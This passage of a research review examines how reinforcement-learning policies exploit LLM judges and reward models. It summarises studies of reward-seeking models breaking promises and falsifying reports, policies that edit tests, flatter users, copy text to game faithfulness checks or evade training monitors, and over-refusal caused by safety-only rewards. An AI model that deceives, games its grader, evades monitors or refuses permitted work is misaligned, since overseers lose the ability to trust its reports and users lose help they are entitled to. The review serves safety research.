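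The two runs without hacking fit the exposure account better. The same bonus for a reassuring closing led to hacking by step 68 on medical questions but never did on instruction following, where such closings are unusual. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in both runs to the rarity of the rewarded behavior. Self-praise at the end of an answer is probably rare too, which would explain its late start without appealing to the odds ratio.

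Both explanations could also be correct. Exposure describes how common a feature is at the start, and the odds ratio indicates whether the rest of the reward then makes it more or less common. Planting self-praise at several rates, as Lyu and colleagues did with their patterns, would show how much each contributes. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also made exploitation start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for the stock phrases and at step 262 instead of 316 for the format.

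### Policies that reason about the grader

Both experiments treat the policy as finding an exploit by chance and then repeating it. A more capable model may form a belief about what its grader rewards and write its answer to match. Its tendency to use a pattern could then change suddenly, before that pattern has ever been rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, because a model whose goal is the grader's approval acts like one whose goal is to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helpful answers.

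The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy was trained on documents in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the grader's preference influences the model more than the users' preference does, each copy will write code in the style it believes the grader prefers. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

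The documents had to name two parties with opposite wishes. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models assumed that others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, whether it conflicted with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or a fictional EU law. The model's behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

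The clearest result is about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
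|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would earn a reward. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to use the style its grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Reversing the documents changed how often the original gpt-oss-120b used the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the changes were 2 and 15 points.

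The evidence is limited because it comes from a single o3 training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase during training was less certain. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. For example, the honesty documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises in both conditions, perhaps by making honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed a slight lean towards the grader in the model trained to please users.

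The graders in these documents were automatic checkers of code, and the experiment didn't train any policy against a judge model, so it doesn't show whether reward-seeking models find a judge's errors sooner. But if a belief can change behaviour by 78 points, as it did in the late o3 checkpoint, a propensity measured before training may soon be out of date. Suppose a policy uses a flattering phrase in one answer out of a thousand, and the judge rewards it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the phrase's exposure is 0.23, far below the level at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. If the policy then infers from its prompts that the judge rewards flattery and uses the phrase in half its answers, the exposure rises to 115.

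## Safety criteria, user approval and misuse of the reward

GRPO works the same way whatever the judge rewards. If every reward *r* between 0 and 1 became 1 − *r*, the spread of rewards within each group would stay the same, and every advantage would keep its size but change sign. A judge that scored rude replies above polite ones would train rudeness as efficiently as the opposite judge trains politeness. A model's handling of harmful requests depends on the reward in the same way.

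Criteria about an answer's form don't settle whether the model should give that answer at all. Suppose two tenants ask how to find their landlord's home address. One needs to serve court papers, and the other wants to frighten him. The policy either explains how to find the address or refuses and gives a reason. Three simple judges would score the possible answers like this:

| Request and answer | Judge scores only directness and detail | Judge scores only harmlessness | Judge scores both kinds of mistake |
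|---|---|---|---|
| Court papers, explains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Court papers, refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat, explains | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge that scores only form ranks the answers identically for both tenants, so the policy learns to help both. The judge that scores only harmlessness never penalises refusals, so a policy that has learned to refuse the second tenant can also start refusing harmless requests that look similar. A reward meant to make a model safe and useful has to credit justified refusals and penalise needless ones.

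### Rewards that count both mistakes

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with a reward of this kind. The judge, GPT-4o, received different instructions depending on whether the training data labelled a request as harmful or harmless. For a harmful request, it gave half a point if the policy's reasoning contained nothing harmful and another half if the final answer clearly refused. For a harmless request, it gave half a point for helping and another half for recognising that the request was harmless but might look sensitive. Refusing a harmless request scored 0.

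The harmless requests had to resemble the harmful ones, or the policy could have told them apart by vocabulary. The researchers masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much this changed the model's probability of refusing. GPT-4o then wrote a harmless request containing the most influential words. In one case, it used words from a request for insider-trading tips in a question about presenting market research at a conference.

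These are the results for a policy with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three tests of each kind:

| Training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests not properly answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.7% |
| GRPO on harmful requests only | 99.9% | 74.3% |
| GRPO with harmless requests added | 98.4% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus a consistency penalty | 97.1% | 31.0% |

Trained without the harmless requests, the policy became almost perfectly safe but failed to help with three quarters of the harmless test questions. This failure did not show in the training reward, which was already close to its maximum after about 40 steps, while needless refusals kept rising until about step 100. Similarly, Yue and Vance's policies stopped giving whole categories of answers because they were trained on too few accepted examples of them.

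Adding the harmless requests cut the failures by more than half and lowered safety by only 1.5 points. However, it also made the policy less safe without the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message. With the template removed, the policy resisted 85.5% of harmful requests, compared with 93.4% for the policy trained without harmless requests. The consistency penalty, which trains the policy to refuse even when the template is missing, brought the rate back to 93.4%.

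*DeShortcut-Align* doesn't include a run that leaves out the safety half of the reward. The closest comparison is the untrained model, which almost never refused a harmless request but resisted fewer than half of the harmful ones. A reward that only penalised needless refusals would not train the policy to resist more of them, and a policy that learned to help whenever a request contained sensitive words might resist even fewer.

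Even when all the answers to a harmless question are helpful, the half point for mentioning that the topic is sensitive can still produce a full-sized update. But the tests count an answer with an unwarranted safety warning as a failure, so some of the remaining 31% may come from remarks that the judge rewarded.

#### Penalising every refusal

A reward based only on harmlessness had much the same effect in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Its developers used it as the judge when training Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 if both the reasoning and the answer were safe and 0 otherwise. When the model answered without reasoning, its refusal rate on the test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

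The 96.6% refusal rate amounts to about 2,135 of the 2,210 test prompts. A good model might refuse most of the 2,000 harmful prompts, but even if this model refused all of them, it must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

The developers' second reward was a separate model's helpfulness score, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe replies. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, so the model responded to most harmful prompts without refusing. WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated 98.1% of those responses safe, while the larger general-purpose model Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe. After training with the first reward, both had rated at least 99.7% safe. Penalising justified refusals along with needless ones seems to have made the model somewhat less safe, though the size of the drop differs between the two evaluators.

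#### Combining safety and helpfulness

OpenAI uses a reward that can credit a refusal without treating all refusals alike. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, so an answer that scores 0 for safety gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with a clear reason and a constructive alternative. For the tenant who wants to frighten his landlord, full instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal that suggests a mediation service 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

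In a controlled comparison with a model trained either to comply or to refuse, the model trained this way was safer on requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. This kind of judge also doesn't need each prompt labeled beforehand as deserving a refusal or not. The *DeShortcut-Align* reward does use such labels, and a wrong one reverses what the judge credits.

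Adding the scores instead of multiplying them makes their relative weights critical. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains a model that handles images and text, adds a reward for safety and subtracts a penalty for needless refusal. When the two had about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers gave safety far more weight. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards for safety and for completing harmless tasks worked better than a single general preference score for all prompts.

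None of these designs removes the trade-off. In the *DeShortcut-Align* comparison, the model with separate rewards failed on only 12% of harmless requests but resisted 79% of harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) concludes that earlier reinforcement-learning methods only partly reduced needless refusals.

### Rewarding what users like

A judge can also predict how much the user would like an answer, which works well when users want what is good for them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when some users don't want what is good for them. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, read the conversation and a description of what the user wanted to hear, then predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10.

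Half of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a harmful choice or agreement with their politics. The others were open to advice or preferred a balanced answer. GPT-4.1-mini, which played no part in training, rated how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful choice or echoed the user's politics. For each model, the researchers took the largest gap between the two groups' ratings at any point in training.

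| Setting | How the policy could recognise users who wanted approval | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot, users with an existing problem such as drinking | Notes describing the user as easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General chatbot, users considering a harmful habit for the first time | The tone of the message | +0.81 |
| General chatbot, political questions | The tone of the message | +0.72 |

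Larger models did less selective harm in the therapy setting and more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and selective harm. The result came close to the therapy result only after they also added the notes about vulnerable users and removed the differences in tone. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that they want approval.

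Size alone didn't stop models from behaving badly in the therapy setting. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. Models' answers before training didn't reliably predict how they would behave later. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion model later had a larger gap than the two smallest models. One likely reason is that the researchers checked 100 answers per model before training, while each run produced 3,000, so the first check could easily have missed rare behaviour.

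Answers didn't have to be harmful to earn higher rewards. In an analysis of 15,636 answers to users who wanted approval, those that asked the user questions tended to earn higher rewards in both advice settings, whether or not they were harmful. But answers with cautious phrases or plain refusals tended to earn lower rewards in all three settings, as did answers that suggested a professional in the two advice settings. A reward for approval therefore tends to penalise justified refusals, which a safety reward has to credit.

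The size of these effects in current products is uncertain because the models are old and fairly small and the users were simulated. The political correlation also depends heavily on individual models, and leaving out one can reduce it to 0.12. The gap is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a model that encouraged everyone to start smoking would have a gap of zero.

#### The GPT-4o update

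A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

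An added signal can have this effect even if the old one keeps its weight. When the primary signal scores several answers almost equally, the differences in total reward come almost entirely from user approval. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, but any method that learns from differences in reward would behave similarly.

The update's results on OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded. A reference judge that shares the training judge's bias has the same limitation.

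This case supports the simulated results only loosely, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The simulated users who wanted approval also gave short-term feedback, since they rated the reply they had just read and not its consequences.

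### Judges become more lenient as the rules multiply

A developer might respond to such failures by adding rules against flattery, harmful advice and needless refusals to the judge's instructions. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) report that longer lists have a drawback. They had six judges check 500 conversations against 57 rules, simplified from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Each judge applied all the rules at once and also each rule in a separate call.

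In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

Liao and colleagues called a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list of rules differed from the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40–80% with all 57.

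Some of that rise would occur even if longer lists had no effect on how judges read each rule. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is 2% with two rules, but 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%, with 57. After a false alarm, a correct verdict on the whole list would count as inconsistent with the separate checks.

The comparisons of individual rules are better evidence, because false alarms can't accumulate in them. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the rate of reported violations changed significantly when the rule appeared in the full list, and it almost always fell. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as being concise. But all six judges also became less likely to report violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

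There are no agreed correct verdicts for these conversations, so a more lenient verdict isn't necessarily worse. A judge given only the rule "be concise" may object to a long answer that would be justified by another rule about being thorough. Lawyers also read a clause in light of the clauses around it, but a statute usually specifies which rule takes priority. A judge model sets the priority itself, and its output may not show which rule it put first.

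Requiring the judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges and increased it for two. Training worked better. GRPO with a reward for agreeing with its own separate verdicts reduced the share of new conversations on which Gemma-4-31B was inconsistent from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions explicitly also helped. Two automatically revised lists made the same judge consistent on a further 18% and 21% of conversations, but inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent before.

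Nobody has trained a policy with these judges, so their effect on a model's behaviour can only be inferred. If a judge overlooks a safety rule for every answer in a group, the rule no longer separates the answers, and the other criteria determine which ones training reinforces. If those criteria favour helpfulness, the policy should become more permissive. But the judge could also overlook a rule against needless refusals, and then the policy would refuse more.

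### Who can change the reward

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that GRPO can also weaken a model's safety training when someone changes the reward. Control over the reward therefore needs about as much protection as control over the model. People who write the criteria, supply or train the judge, or supply text that the judge reads all have some of that control.

#### The criteria

Someone who can edit the judge's criteria can change what the policy learns without having access to the policy itself. Changing one sentence could lead the judge to give high scores to harmful answers, or to refusals on a harmless subject such as tenants' rights. An editor who means well may also misjudge the effect of a change, so checking only for hostile edits would miss some of the damage. Developers can limit who may edit the criteria, require a second person to approve each change, and keep every earlier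 version.

Developers can also have the judge score a fixed set of stored answers before each training run. The set should contain harmful and harmless requests, each with one answer that helps and one that refuses. A judge that has become more permissive will give higher scores to answers that help with harmful requests, while one that has become more restrictive will give higher scores to refusals of harmless requests. Either change can leave the judge's overall acceptance rate the same. Because a new rule can alter how a judge applies the old ones, the test has to cover the whole list of rules, not just the edited part.

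#### The judge

Tampering with the judge is harder to see, because its weights can't be read like a list of rules. Whoever trains it could make it lenient or strict on one subject without changing the rest, and high average accuracy would not rule this out. In Yue and Vance's experiment, twelve verdicts out of 750 determined whether a policy kept answering a whole category of questions. A developer can compare the judge with one from another supplier, subject by subject, and have people examine the disagreements. The test questions should stay private so that the supplier can't prepare the judge for them.

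Small tests are weak evidence that a judge is reliable. If a judge makes no mistakes on 30 independent examples of a subject, its true error rate on that subject could still be close to 10% (with no mistakes, the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples). Sensitive subjects therefore need hundreds of examples each.

Access control also matters. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that nobody has replaced the approved judge, but not that the judge was sound in the first place. When the judge runs on another company's servers, the developer can't compute a checksum and should instead repeat the fixed test regularly, since the company may update the model without notice.

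#### The text the judge reads

Some of the text a judge reads comes from the policy, such as the invented refusals that several judges scored highly. Other text may come from web pages, uploaded files or user feedback, any of which could contain false evidence or instructions aimed at the judge. Such text could raise a harmful answer's score, or make a sound answer look dangerous so that a refusal scores higher.

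The judge's prompt can label outside text as material to assess, not instructions, but a model may not always follow that distinction. A stronger safeguard is to give the judge only the text it needs and record exactly what it received. Developers can then rescore a sample without the outside text and have a person review the largest score changes. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a judge may need a source to check a claim. Limiting how much feedback each account can contribute makes it harder for a small group of users to steer the reward.

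#### Checking the trained policy

Tests of the judge won't catch everything, so the policy needs to be tested too. Microsoft advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model. The evaluators should be independent of the reward, which is why the Qwen3Guard developers didn't use Qwen3Guard to measure the safety of models trained with it as the reward. Results for harmful and harmless requests also need to be reported separately. A model that refuses ten more harmless requests and ten fewer harmful ones has the same total refusal rate as before, although it has become worse at handling both.

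Restoring the original judge doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from an altered one. Developers need to keep earlier checkpoints and record the criteria, judge and outside text used in training each, so that they can return to the last checkpoint trained on a sound reward.

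## What reduces exploitation of the judge, and what it costs

A developer whose policy exploits its judge can correct the score, improve the judge or change the training run. Each approach has worked in some experiments, but often the fix stops one exploit and the policy learns another that nobody is measuring.

### Correcting one bias at a time

The simplest fix is to find a feature the judge overrates and remove its effect on the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To measure length bias, they gave each school mathematics problem three answers: a concise correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and a padded correct one that averaged 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer each of the two correct answers to the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured padding. Several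 newer ones were biased against it and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length.

All five models also favored wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

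The correction changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged this state over hedged answers and over direct ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's state *h* that lies along this direction:

corrected state = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

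If the state were (3, 4) and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the corrected state would be (0, 4), and the first number could no longer affect the score. The method reduced biases involving answer length, hedging and answer position without noticeably harming accuracy on a general benchmark. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers on questions where they had not, which is roughly what a developer would want.

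The method did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction. It also requires access to the judge's internals, so developers who use the judge through another company's API can't apply it.

Developers also have to measure the bias of the particular judge they use. In a separate study also titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that Llama and Gemini judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. A length penalty that offset the Gemini judges' bias would worsen Claude's bias toward shorter answers.

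### Why the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction that works on stored answers can still produce a worse policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against one of the same five reward models, with a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment included four runs at each of three weights for the length penalty (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA's open questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

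Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It follows from the way training weighs answers against each other. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β). Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer equally often, β is 1, and a length penalty takes 3 points off the long answer:

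| Answer | Reward | Share after training | Reward with length penalty | Share after training with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 3 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
| Short and confident | 2 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| Short and cautious | 1 | 9% | 1 | 24% |

The reward model gave the confident answer the same reward in both cases. It always overrated confidence, but this bias had little effect on the policy when long answers scored even higher.

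Part of the increase in confidence in the experiment may have come simply from the pressure to be brief. Hedges use tokens, so a policy trained to give shorter answers may drop them even if the reward model doesn't score confident answers higher. Under either explanation, the developer's attempt to shorten answers also made the model overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results of a correction by what happens to the true quality of the policy's answers and to the biases that the correction did not target:

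| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Partial success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The trained policy writes different answers, and the correction may work differently on those. An evaluator can tell the three apart by examining the answers that the corrected reward leads to and tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with this evidence. Some may well have succeeded, but their published results can't establish it.

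### Copying instead of answering

A format penalty meant to prevent gaming backfired in models that answer from retrieved documents. Judges of such models often check whether the documents support the answer, and text copied from the documents passes that check easily. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models of this kind on word-based measures that were quick to compute and stood in for the judges' criteria. In a controlled comparison with six matched seeds, the rate of verbatim copying was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone.

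The penalty saturated, meaning it stopped growing beyond a certain point. One plausible explanation is that answers in a group often received the same maximum penalty, which canceled out when GRPO compared them, so their ranking depended on overlap with the documents.

The copying reduced accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the trained policies averaged an accuracy of 0.21, against 0.51 for the untrained models, when Nagori counted only answers that a policy stated itself. A judge without a reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. Averages of RAGAS Faithfulness, a common metric, were also misleading because it returned no score for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions. However, policies kept their accuracy when they gamed the judge by repeating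 the question inside a tag or by copying only after stating an answer.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give a simple account of why copying is so attractive. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model considered supported by the passages. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, this reward is

reward = *s*ₐ + ρ (*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

where *s*ₐ is the share of supported sentences among those the model wrote itself, and *s*꜀ is the same share among copied ones. According to human labels on one dataset, the passages failed to support 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. With those rates, a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying all of them raises its reward from about 0.92 to 0.98 without becoming any more reliable.

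Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without two common defences:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Average length in words | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Exact match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
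| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence here is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The reward rose in every row. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the policy then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions and gave fewer correct answers than with no defence.

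#### Crediting only what the developer wants

Pham and colleagues changed what earns credit instead of adding another penalty. In their method, a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The method also gives each sentence its own advantage by comparing it with every other sentence written for the same question. Ordinary GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage, so it treats copied sentences almost the same as well-supported ones the model wrote itself. Among the sentences it either reinforced or discouraged in Pham and colleagues' samples, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the well-supported self-written ones.

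Across four models and five datasets, the new method lowered the median error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%, with no rise in copying, refusals or empty sentences. When two language-model judges compared whole answers, they rated models trained this way about as highly as the originals and rated every other training method lower. The extra computation is one more call to the checker per self-written sentence. The developer must also know in advance what a worthless sentence looks like, which is easier for copying than for flattery.

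Ordinary penalties can still be useful. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two language models learned to write formal descriptions of business processes. A one-point penalty for invalid output made no significant difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely produced any. Without the penalty, Qwen2.5-14B started following a template, and its score for correct syntax was 0.750, compared with 0.888 with the penalty. The penalty's value depended on how the model already tended to write, so a developer can't assume that a penalty that worked in one project will work in another.

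Adding more penalties also has a drawback, because penalties that overlap punish the same behaviour several times. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a growing list of penalties for newly discovered exploits. A language model screens each proposed penalty and rejects any that overlaps with the list.

### Training the judge on its own mistakes

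Corrections to the score are meant to offset the judge's errors without removing them. Retraining the judge can remove some of the errors, but only if someone finds them first.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to search for its own errors. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, it picks a likely next token that also raises the reward. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, it uses a normally trained language model and picks tokens that lower the reward. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for 5% of the training pairs, kept the answers that the reward model had ranked wrongly, and retrained the reward model with the correct rankings added.

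The retrained reward models were as accurate as before on ordinary answers. On average, they were also more robust to edits that added padding or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. Policies trained with them were about as useful, readable and varied as before.

However, REFORM's coverage was weaker for bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy can exploit. Training pushes the policy towards these answers, whereas underrating a good answer only loses some reward. Retraining the judge can also introduce new weaknesses, as it did in the one that Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned.

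#### Using the current policy's answers

Training the judge on answers from the policy it will score is a more direct way to find the errors that matter. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta did this with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. They sampled 16 of its answers to each problem in a set of difficult mathematics questions, had gpt-oss-120b mark them right or wrong, and used 18,774 of these examples to train Qwen3-32B as a reasoning judge. That judge then supplied the reward without seeing reference answers.

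| Judge used in training | Policy's average score in five mathematics competitions | Policy's score in physics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not trained as a judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's answers | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, not trained as a judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained as a judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
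| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The trained judge produced a better policy than gpt-oss-120b, the model that had supplied the judge's training labels. The source of the training answers also mattered. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on answers from a weaker Llama model or from the stronger Qwen3-8B, it became better at judging answers of that kind, but the policy did not benefit.

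The policy trained with the trained judge scored only 1.5 points higher than the policy trained with the same judge untrained, and it did worse on one of the five competitions (27.5 against 31.0). Most of the improvement over the original policy came from using a large reasoning judge, rather than from training that judge. Training the judge took 128 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy.

Training raised the small judge's accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.9%, but raised the large judge's from 70.3% to 81.1%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be much more capable than the policy. But they compared judges of different sizes with the same policy, so the large judge's own skill, rather than its lead over the policy, would explain the result equally well.

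#### How long a judge stays valid

A judge trained on the starting policy's answers may become outdated as training changes the policy. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied a similar problem with successive generations of models. They trained nine judges (three base models, each with three training methods) to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42–50%.

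All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This drop alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The stronger evidence is that, on the same answers from newer models, judges trained on such answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the older ones. The judges trained on newer answers were also about as good at judging the older models, so a developer loses little by switching to them.

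In tests by Singh and colleagues with one training method and three base models, updating an existing judge reduced the accuracy it lost on newer answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. For two of the three models, the updated judge came within a point of one trained from scratch on newer answers.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training. Updating a judge therefore requires new questions as well as new answers. The study trained no policies, and its problems had known solutions. On open-ended tasks, the new labels would usually come from another model. If the policy has learned to deceive that model too, retraining on that model's labels would teach the judge to accept the deception.

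### Penalising or discarding suspect answers

A developer can also keep the judge unchanged and add a monitor, a second model that looks for exploits during training. Answers the monitor flags are then penalised or left out of the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small policy with three tasks whose rewards had known flaws. Simple penalties mostly failed, because the policy learned to write exploits that the monitor missed. Stronger penalties suppressed more of the exploitation but broke some runs. Discarding flagged answers did not help when the monitor was a language-model judge. This makes sense, since the policy was still rewarded for the exploits the monitor missed and received no penalty for the ones it caught.

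A small calculation shows what the penalty has to achieve and how false alarms weaken it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 point with probability *s* and an exploit always earns 1. The monitor flags a share *c* of exploits and a share *f* of honest attempts, and each flag costs *P* points. Honest attempts then have the higher expected reward if

(*c* − *f*) *P* > 1 − *s*

With *s* at 0.4, *c* at 0.8, *f* at 0.1 and *P* at 1, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.6, so an honest attempt earns more expected reward than an exploit. If the policy finds a kind of exploit that the monitor flags only half the time, the left side falls to 0.4 and the exploit earns more. Doubling the penalty makes the honest attempt better again, but false alarms then reduce its expected reward from 0.4 to 0.2.

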